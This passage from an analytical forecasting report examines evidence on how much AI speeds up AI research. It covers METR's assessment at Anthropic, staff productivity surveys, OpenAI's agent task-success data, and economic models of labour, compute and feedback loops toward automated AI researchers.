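The two field studies point to different explanations for why gains grow over time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output rose by about 12% when a programmer started using AI, and most of the later gain was associated with accumulated use. The gap between AI users and non-users didn't widen after any of three new Claude models came out. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. Their gains levelled off for months, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, which suggests that the new model, rather than practice, caused the increase.

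The evidence that better models increase uplift seems somewhat stronger than the evidence that practice does. By the last of the three releases, He and colleagues had only 36 programmers without AI to compare against, and productive people accumulate more AI use anyway. Which factor matters most affects forecasts. If it is practice, uplift could keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving, but if it is better models, uplift should follow capability more closely.

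### Newer models, whole projects and AI research

Random assignment is still the best way to separate the effect of AI from the habits of the people who choose to use it. But trials are slow, and models change every few months. METR's second trial began before Opus 4.5 existed, and He and colleagues used company records that end in April 2026. None of these studies covers models as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

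Trials also get more expensive as AI improves, because some of the tasks have to be done without it. At an uplift of 1.2x, a task that takes an hour with AI takes 72 minutes by hand. At 20x, the same one-hour task takes 20 hours by hand, which would cost $3,000 at METR's original rate of pay. A trial could therefore become unaffordable well before uplift reaches the level forecasters expect of an Automated Coder.

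METR's trials timed single tasks in ordinary software, so they did not measure longer delays, like months spent on the wrong feature. AI research adds other delays, such as waiting for experiments to run. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial of whole research projects, though in social science rather than AI. Researchers gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code. After six months, they had started 14% more data-based projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

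The trial was a weak test of AI's full effect because the control group could use AI too. Of the scientists with free access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. Six months is also a short time to finish a social-science paper, so some of the extra projects may still lead to publications.

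## Measurements from inside AI companies

Trials with ordinary programmers can't show how much AI helps the companies that build it, because engineers there use the newest models, including unreleased ones, and have far more compute to run them on. In the second half of 2026, these companies began to publish more about what their AI agents do. The figures describe real AI development, which is the work an Automated Coder would have to take over. But the companies choose what to publish, and nobody has a control group working without AI.

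### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From mid-August to the end of October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. It does accept free use of their models.

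The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's chart shows recent growth of 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

The interval covers only the error in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1x, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9x, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

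The acceleration falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may be too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have been late to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which case some of its later rapid progress was catching up.

Unreleased models make a lasting speedup more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump with Mythos Preview, followed by progress at Anthropic's old pace, could explain the public models alone. The newer internal models don't fit that explanation. dprkay refitted METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope also matches the data well. A forecaster should extrapolate the new slope but not the jump, which may not happen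 again.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. They based this estimate on more than the benchmark scores, and it doesn't cover open-ended work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also starting to saturate.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Other explanations are harder to rule out. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guesses that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 but that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The 80% estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's own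 staff did not agree on a figure.

The guess implies an AI-driven acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up overall AI progress. When progress doubles, each year brings an extra year's worth of progress at the old rate. If AI supplies 80% of that extra progress, the AI-driven acceleration is 1.8x. With the same share, it would be 1.24x if overall progress were 1.3x the old rate, as METR has it, and 2.6x if overall progress were 3x. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, which would lower the 1.8x figure to under 1.5x.

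So far, AI mostly helps people do research. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review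 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and thinks Anthropic has crossed its dramatic-acceleration threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her reading depends on the baseline, because 1.9 times Anthropic's own earlier rate is close to the threshold, but 1.4 times the rate of all developers is well short of it.

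### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster.

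Outsiders can therefore check the AECI trend, at least roughly, but not the evidence for the 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this either because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful to forecasters, who otherwise have to infer that progress from guesses about compute.

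Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, since METR was free to state its conclusions and disclose which ones depended on hidden evidence. But METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

Some details of the process affect how much to trust the result. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access later if it criticises redactions. However, Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they were looking for evidence of it.

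### What staff say about their own speed

Staff give much higher numbers when asked how much faster they work. In a March 2026 Anthropic survey, the median answer was that AI multiplied output by 4. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system in October, the average answer was about 12x for the best internal model. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The LessWrong user wunan quotes another Anthropic survey, of heavy users, in which the median was 2x and the mean was above 3x, which implies that a few people gave very high answers.

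Answers like these are hard to interpret because the question can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a demanding definition. By that definition, AI gives a 4x uplift to labour if Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the essay, considers a 4x uplift in this sense very unlikely. An engineer who answers "4x" may mean only that the programs he now writes with AI would have taken four times as long by hand.

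Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also cited a staff survey on model use as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and thought the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and earlier research had shown that people judge their own gains badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion about risk, but based on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

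METR also faulted the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By November, METR thought this was happening.

### What eight times as much code implies

Code output is easier to measure than productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), the lead author of METR's first time-horizon paper, worked out what this implies for researchers. He stresses that the conclusion is his own and that others at METR disagree.

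In his simplest model, the uplift is:

U = M^β

M is the factor by which code output increased, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83x. This assumes that AI does not help with the other half of the job.

The model also assumes one particular degree of substitution between code and other work. To relax this, Kwa uses two equations:

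U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here g is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other kinds of work. Below 1 it replaces them poorly, and above 1 fairly well. Nobody knows σ for AI research, but Kwa's answer hardly depends on it:

| σ | Coding speed-up (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
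| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If code replaces other work poorly, researchers shift their time away from coding, so producing 8 times as much code requires AI to make coding enormously faster. If code replaces other work well, they code nearly all day, and a modest speed-up is enough. When code output has multiplied by about 7.4 (M ≈ 7.4), these two effects happen to almost cancel, and the uplift is nearly the same in both cases. The estimates diverge if output keeps growing. At 20 times as much code, the uplift is 3.4x if code is a poor substitute (σ = 0.5) and 6.0x if it is a good one (σ = 2).

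Earlier evidence on ordinary programmers fits this poorly. Demirer and colleagues' data on autocomplete suggested an elasticity of 0.25 between code and later work. At that value, 8 times as much code would require AI to make coding about 270 times faster, which nobody reports. The two elasticities don't measure quite the same thing, but the mismatch suggests either that other work slows Anthropic's researchers less than it slows ordinary programmers, or that much of the new code is worth less than the old.

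Kwa takes seriously the second possibility, that AI may write more lines for the same function. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, programmers with AI wrote perhaps 1.83 times as many lines (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Correcting for this leaves 4.4 times as much code. If AI also speeds up important code less than unimportant code, the uplift is between 1.84x and 2.08x. However, wordier code probably doesn't explain most of the rise. Output rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, to 5.8 times and then 8 times, without the models becoming much wordier.

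Researchers also ask AI for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. For example, someone at METR redid a project's entire statistical method just as a sanity check. People may also spend more time coding because it has become fun. After accounting for these doubts, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x. If AI also makes the rest of the job 1.3 times faster, the estimate from his simplest model rises from 2.83x to 3.22x.

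An uplift to researchers does not speed up the whole company by the same factor, because experiments need compute as well as people. Kwa uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute held fixed, it converts the various uplifts as follows:

| Estimate | Uplift | Implied AI-driven acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5x | 1.7x |
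| Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | 4x | 2.1x |
| Anthropic's chat polls, October 2026 | 12x | 3.9x |

In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI's effect was "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress, which is hard to reconcile with a real uplift of 4x in March. The October polls imply more than twice METR's estimate for the same month. Kwa's figure is close to the 1.8x that follows from METR's assessment. This agreement is encouraging but loose, because the dates differ by several months and both figures are partly guesses. The exponents in the formula are also uncertain.

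### What OpenAI's agents do all day

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers day-to-day work in the company's research organisation up to mid-August. By then the median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth over $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked, up from less than one before June. Running time includes failed attempts, so it is a poor measure of useful work.

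Researchers were also contributing code faster, and the number of experiments per person reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI warns that its compute had also grown a lot, so these gains can't all be attributed to AI. Employees posted fewer requests for technical help from colleagues. Several teams saw attendance fall at their help sessions, and one stopped holding them to work on other improvements.

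OpenAI sorted its agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August it had grown, as had technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. This is useful evidence about the gap between an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher, because the latter has to choose what to work on.

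Total activity can also hide changes in what a company is working on. In August, OpenAI restricted Astra, its new and strongest model, to more secure environments after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing power, so total use in those workloads barely changed.

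### Success on delegated tasks

The most useful figures for a forecaster are how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge the outcome of each task and estimate how long it would have taken a person. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) updates these measurements. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents now finish 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March.

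Whether agents need help matters because an Automated Coder would have no human engineers to help it. In the September data, someone had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents had succeeded at 60% of all tasks of that length, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help.

AI agents' results differ greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeed 79% of the time at checking on training runs but fail 75% of the time on complex inference code, the software that runs finished models. This is evidence against an early Automated Coder, since inference code is core engineering. Udinmwen also puts the heaviest users' spending at up to $23,000 a day, so cost isn't keeping these researchers from using more AI. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

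Anthropic's closest equivalent is a September 2026 estimate of the share of its research and development that AI performs. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, calls the change over twelve months "nothing short of a paradigm shift". Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027. The share of work AI performs is harder to use in a forecast than a success rate, because it can rise when staff hand over many easy tasks, and the last few per cent may be the hardest to automate.

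### Naam's argument that the benchmarks mislead

In November 2026 Naam compared OpenAI's data, and similar data in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, with forecasts based on benchmarks. He compared 80% time horizons, which he got for the benchmark forecasts by converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR-style horizons.

| Benchmark-based figure | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
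|---|---|---|
| Conversion for the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Conversion for the frontier on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last row starts from a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours, so OpenAI's own 80% horizon is about 12 minutes and Google's about 9. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening. He concludes that forecasters should replace benchmark trends with data from real work. He used almost no data from Anthropic, which he criticises for publishing less than OpenAI.

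Naam addresses three objections to the comparison in an addendum. One is that the index may be a poor guide to time horizons, and METR's measurements support this objection. A fifth of Mythos Preview's 16-hour time horizon in April is 3.2 hours, which would have grown to about 8 hours by September at METR's latest estimate of the growth rate. That is less than a third of Naam's 26.7 hours, and would lower his ratio for OpenAI from 133 to about 40. The true ratio could be higher, because 16 hours was only a lower limit for Mythos Preview.

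Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The internal figures come from those two companies, while the frontier figure can come from one company's model, so part of the gap in the last row may reflect differences between companies. The first row avoids this problem and still shows a gap of 33x to 41x.

The third objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug in code it has no permission to change, or to make an idea work that can't work. METR's test tasks mostly exclude such cases. Even a small share of them has a large effect at 80% reliability. Take again an AI that has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes on tasks that are possible:

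| Share of impossible tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 48 minutes |
| 10% | 3.1 hours | 22 minutes |
| 15% | 2.6 hours | 10 minutes |
| 20% | 2.2 hours | none |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of five, even though the AI is no worse. If 20% are impossible, even a perfect AI could not have an 80% horizon.

OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. A curve through success rates of 80% on 12-minute tasks and 46% on tasks of about three hours reaches 50% at about two hours, so the 50% horizon is about 11 times the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six on METR's tasks. GPT-6 Astra can do tasks of about a week in METR's tests, so the gap between METR's and OpenAI's results at 50% is about 20x, smaller than Naam's 33x but still large. Part of this gap may come from which humans the model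 is compared with. Contractors were far slower than maintainers on METR's own code, and an OpenAI researcher is more like a maintainer.

Changes in what people delegate can slow the growth of the measured horizon, while a constant share of impossible tasks can lower the horizon but not slow its growth. OpenAI reports that its researchers now hand over longer and higher-level work than in January. If impossible tasks rose from 10% to 15% of requests while the AI's horizon on the rest doubled to eight hours, the measured 80% horizon would fall from 22 minutes to 20, and the 50% horizon would rise from 3.1 hours to 5.3.

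The type of work matters in the same way. With equal numbers of training-run checks and inference-coding tasks, the rates that Udinmwen reports average 52%. With three coding tasks for every check, they average 38%, so a shift from the first mix to the second would make the agents look worse even if their abilities hadn't changed. Delegation can also make AI look more capable than it is, because people don't hand over work that they expect it to fail at. The sample also excludes the high-level planning that researchers keep for themselves.

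The rise from 23% to 46% suggests faster growth than Naam describes. On a curve like METR's, with the slope used in the examples above, it means the horizon grew about 3.4-fold. If the newer figure is from October, the horizon doubled about every four months, close to METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do reliably inside these companies, but the evidence that AI is improving much more slowly on real work than on benchmarks is weak.

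Forecasts based on those two claims differ by years. If the gap stays at 33x, or about five doublings, it delays the forecast date by 18 months at METR's latest pace. If the gap keeps widening, the delay has no fixed size and the benchmark trend can't be used to predict a date. Companies could find out which is happening by giving each new model the same sample of old requests, so that changes in delegation don't affect the result.

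## Whether automated research speeds up AI progress

An AI that can do research can help build a better AI, which can then do more of the research. The strength of this feedback largely determines how long a company takes to get from an Automated Coder (AC) to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). This step may take months if the feedback is strong, because the AC speeds up the remaining work, but it may take years if the feedback is weak. The strength depends mainly on whether extra research labour is useful without extra computing power for experiments, and on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

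### Labour and research compute

Researchers think of ideas and write code, and they need computing power to test whether the ideas work. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula for combining the two:

research progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour, research compute and the rate of progress are each measured as a multiple of their starting level. Research compute is used for experiments, not for the final training run of a released model. Doubling labour alone multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doubling research compute alone multiplies it by 1.37, and doubling both doubles it. To speed up progress 1.7x through labour alone, a company needs 1.7^(1/0.55), or about 2.6, times as much labour.

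The exponents are rough estimates. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company spends its money efficiently, each input's exponent equals its share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a labour exponent of one third, doubling labour gives only a 1.26x acceleration, and a 1.7x acceleration needs 4.9 times the labour.

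Running more copies of an AI increases the effective labour supply less than proportionally. Making every researcher ten times as fast helps far more than having ten times as many, because large teams are less efficient per person. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched a tenfold uplift by hiring any number of people.

Faster research speeds up overall AI progress by less than the formula suggests, because part of that progress comes from bigger training runs. Suppose better methods and growth in training compute each supply half of the progress. To double the overall pace without faster growth in training compute, methods have to improve three times as fast, which takes 7.4 times the labour. The 12x uplift in Anthropic's October staff polls would speed up research 3.9x, but overall progress only about 2.5x.

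### Can labour replace compute?

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Pilots and aeroplanes are complements, because an airline that is short of aeroplanes gains little from hiring more pilots. Researchers who are short of chips can choose their experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run and test ideas on small models, which makes labour a substitute for compute. But if researchers can't tell whether an idea works without training a large model, labour and compute are complements.

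Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. In Greenblatt's formula, σ is 1. The table keeps his weights and holds compute fixed, but varies σ. Forecasters' guesses for the uplift from an AC start at about 20x.

| Labour | Progress if σ = 0.5 (complements) | Progress if σ = 1 | Progress if σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.5x | 1.5x |
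| 20x | 2.1x | 5.2x | 8.5x |
| 100x | 2.2x | 12.6x | 35x |
| Unlimited | 2.2x | no limit | no limit |

With twice the labour, the columns barely differ, so a company with a modest uplift can't tell from its own progress which column applies to it. By the time it has an AC, the columns differ by a factor of four.

In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from AI companies' staffing and compute. Chips have become cheaper relative to salaries. If compute and labour are substitutes, companies should buy so many more chips that compute's share of their spending grows, whereas if they are complements, that share should shrink. Whitfill and Wu found that labour could easily replace compute when they counted raw compute, but could hardly replace it when they counted how many experiments the compute could run at the scale of the largest models.

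The two answers differ because models keep growing. A company with ten times the compute may not be able to run any more full-scale experiments than before. Which answer is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small models. Some methods show benefits only at large scale, which is a reason to favour the second answer.

The price data are also poor. Some compute came through partnerships, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, and may not have been bought at market prices. Staff receive much of their pay in shares. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive and suggest an experiment in which companies randomly give some teams more labour or compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

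### When ideas get harder to find

A company that makes progress faster also uses up its easy ideas faster. The "return to research" is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort (labour and research compute combined) doubles. If efficiency and effort both grow 3x a year, the return is 1, and each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the one before.

Suppose a company stops hiring and buying chips, so that only better AI can increase its research effort. With a return of 1, progress keeps a constant pace if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. Progress speeds up if effort rises by more than that and slows if it rises by less. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that an AC needs five doublings, a 32-fold gain, to become a SAR, though nobody knows the real size of that gap.

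| Research effort after each doubling of efficiency | Time for the second doubling | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 months | 15.5 years |
| 1.5x | 8 months | 4.8 years |
| 2x | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 2.5x | 4.8 months | 1.7 years |
| 3x | 4 months | 1.3 years |

Hiring and new chips would shorten all of these times, but the spread among them shows why forecasters who agree on when the AC will arrive can disagree by years about when the SAR will.

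Reaching the 2x row is difficult because, with Greenblatt's exponents and fixed compute, doubling research effort takes 3.5 times the labour. Progress would slow down if better efficiency only let the company run twice as many copies of the same AI, so the AIs also have to become better researchers.

In the rows beneath the 2x row, each doubling is quicker than the last. In the 2.5x row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 30 months, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow the growth into an S-curve long before that, but nobody knows when those frictions would begin.

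### An estimate of the feedback today

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress has already become self-sustaining, by which they mean that it would keep speeding up even if human labour and compute stopped growing. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because automated researchers also run out of easy ideas.

Their model follows the loop from algorithmic efficiency to AI capability, from capability to research effort, and from effort back to efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of these links multiply to more than 1:

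return to research × gain in effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is set at 1 because efficiency and effort have both grown about 3x a year. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The gain in research effort therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

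Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the real figure is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a 4x uplift, which matches 9% growth per point compounded over 16 points. On these numbers the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, though the team thinks it is getting stronger.

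The 4x figure and the 15% threshold are both uncertain. The 4x is an uplift to labour and is probably too high. With fixed compute and Greenblatt's exponents, it raises research effort only 2.1x, or about 5% per ECI point. But the 15% threshold may also be too high, because it is based on a 3x rate of algorithmic progress that covers only pretraining, while the ECI also reflects later training.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Gain in effort needed per ECI point |
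|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6x | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% |

At 10x a year, Anson Ho's best guess for all stages of training, the team's 9% would pass and the corrected 5% would not.

The staff figures also suggest that the newest models add more per ECI point. The figures rose from 4x to 12x between March and October 2026, while the best ECI score would have risen about 10 points at its usual pace. That is 12% per point for labour and about 6% for research effort, which is close to the lowest threshold in the table. This is weak evidence, because the two sets of answers may not be comparable. The conclusion that the loop isn't self-sustaining still seems slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

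### Why an acceleration might not last

AI will probably speed up some parts of model development more than others. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls to 55% of what it was, a gain of 1.8x. Even an infinite improvement in that stage would give only 2x. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up until the other stage accounts for most of the compute.

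In a METR test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' improvements cost about $2,500 in labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. This is direct evidence that AI agents can run out of easy ideas, though it comes from one small, heavily studied problem.

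Training compute could impose a harder limit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both equal 10, capability is 100. If automated researchers then raised A to 1,000, capability would stay at 100 until T also rose, because the company lacks the compute to use the better algorithms.

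Real algorithms aren't this dependent on scale, and researchers may have favoured large-scale methods because they expected their compute to keep growing. If the supply were fixed, they could look for methods that suit smaller training runs, as university laboratories already do.

Companies can also get around the compute limit by using revenue from better AI to buy more chips. This loop is slower because chips and power stations take time to build, but it can work even if labour can't replace compute.

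For the SAR, the most important question may be which skills improve. AI could get much better at optimising code, where a computer can check each result, without learning to choose research directions. Cunningham and colleagues cite one encouraging comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers 50% of the time and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. That comparison covers only picking the better next step, which is one part of research taste.

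### Did research compute speed up Anthropic?

Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, rather than METR's 80%, because an AI that makes researchers more productive also gives the company a reason to buy them more compute.

His calculation starts from Greenblatt's formula. If AI multiplies labour by K and the company also multiplies research compute by K, progress rises by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. Other causes account for the remaining 20%. This split lowers the AI-driven acceleration from 1.8x to 1.44x.

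METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that finding does not cover compute for experiments. Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher who felt "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". This fits Tadepalli's account and also suggests that labour and compute are complements.

The argument depends on each extra unit of compute costing the same as the last. If the price rises as Anthropic buys more, the company will buy less than it otherwise would, and AI's share of the credit will be larger. Tadepalli calculates that this share reaches 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rises about 2.5x with every doubling of compute. If labour and compute are complements, the share stays below 75% even if the cost rises 4x.

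Such a steep rise seems unlikely for now. Epoch AI found that financing was not an immediate obstacle to Anthropic's growth. The company can also move chips from other uses, though it loses revenue if it takes them from customers.

Anthropic may have adjusted slowly. AI could account for 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal increase in research compute after a full year. Tadepalli finds this implausible because dividing up compute is one of the most important decisions such a company makes. METR's figure could also be right if labour had a much larger exponent. But Epoch AI's estimates suggest that companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which points to an exponent below 0.55.

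A more serious weakness is that the argument infers what Anthropic did from its incentives, without measuring it. Anthropic's compute spending was already growing about 4x a year, and continued growth at that rate can't explain faster progress. For labour and compute to have sped up progress 1.8x together, research compute would have to be 1.8 times its old trend, which means growing about 7x in the year instead of 4x. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates compute at only one point in time, so it can't show whether research compute grew faster than before.

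Diminishing returns offer an indirect check on whether automated research speeds up progress. A year at double speed uses up two years' worth of ideas. If research effort normally has to triple each year to keep progress steady, then by the end of that year the company needs 3 times the effort it would normally have by then to keep the old pace, and 6 times to keep the double pace. Keeping the double pace takes 26 times the usual labour without extra compute, or 6 times if compute grows in step.

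Even Anthropic's staff polls gave only a 12x increase in labour, which favours Tadepalli. But if effort normally grows 2x a year, the company needs 4x its usual effort, which 12x the labour can provide without extra compute. The check also assumes that research produced the whole speedup. If nostalgebraist is right that much of it came from Anthropic's late adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning, labour and compute need not have grown so much.

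Tadepalli's split seems plausible, but part of the dispute is about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought extra compute only because AI had made it useful, METR could reasonably credit AI with the benefit. Forecasters can use the 80% figure if they expect research compute to keep growing in step with AI labour, but should use the 44% figure if they expect a chip shortage or government caps on research compute.

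The lower figure becomes more relevant as AI approaches an AC. A company can match a small uplift by moving chips between projects. But expanding its research compute 20-fold would take more than two years at 4x growth a year, and longer once its compute can grow only as fast as the world's chip production.

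## Models that combine the evidence into a date

Extending a single trend ignores how the trends affect one another. AI improves more slowly if companies buy chips more slowly, and better AI speeds up AI research. Some forecasters therefore simulate the trends together. The most detailed simulation covering the coding and research milestones is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and updated in April, August and November 2026.

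Two of the group's forecasters, Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, each choose their own values for the model's inputs, so the model gives two sets of dates. Brendan Halstead added a third set in August.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The model starts from projections of the leading company's compute and staff. Both grow more slowly in later years as the company reaches limits on chips, investment and recruits. The model allocates fixed shares of the compute to training, experiments and running AI programmers, and measures AI capability by effective compute.

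The forecaster then sets the level of effective compute at which AI becomes an Automated Coder (AC). In the first version, the forecaster did this by guessing the 80% time horizon an AC would have and extending METR's trend until it reached that horizon.

Below that level, AI can do only some coding tasks, and the share it can do follows an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of effective compute rises. The curve levels off at 105% rather than 100%, because otherwise a few tasks would always need a human. Programmers move to the tasks that AI can't do yet, and those tasks limit the overall pace, since extra work on one task hardly makes up for a shortage on another. The model also allows for the inefficiency of large teams by taking the square root of total coding labour, so 100 times as many programmers get the coding done only ten times as fast.

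Coding labour and computing power together determine how much experimenting the company can do:

X = [a × K^(0.65ρ) + (1 − a) × W^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ)

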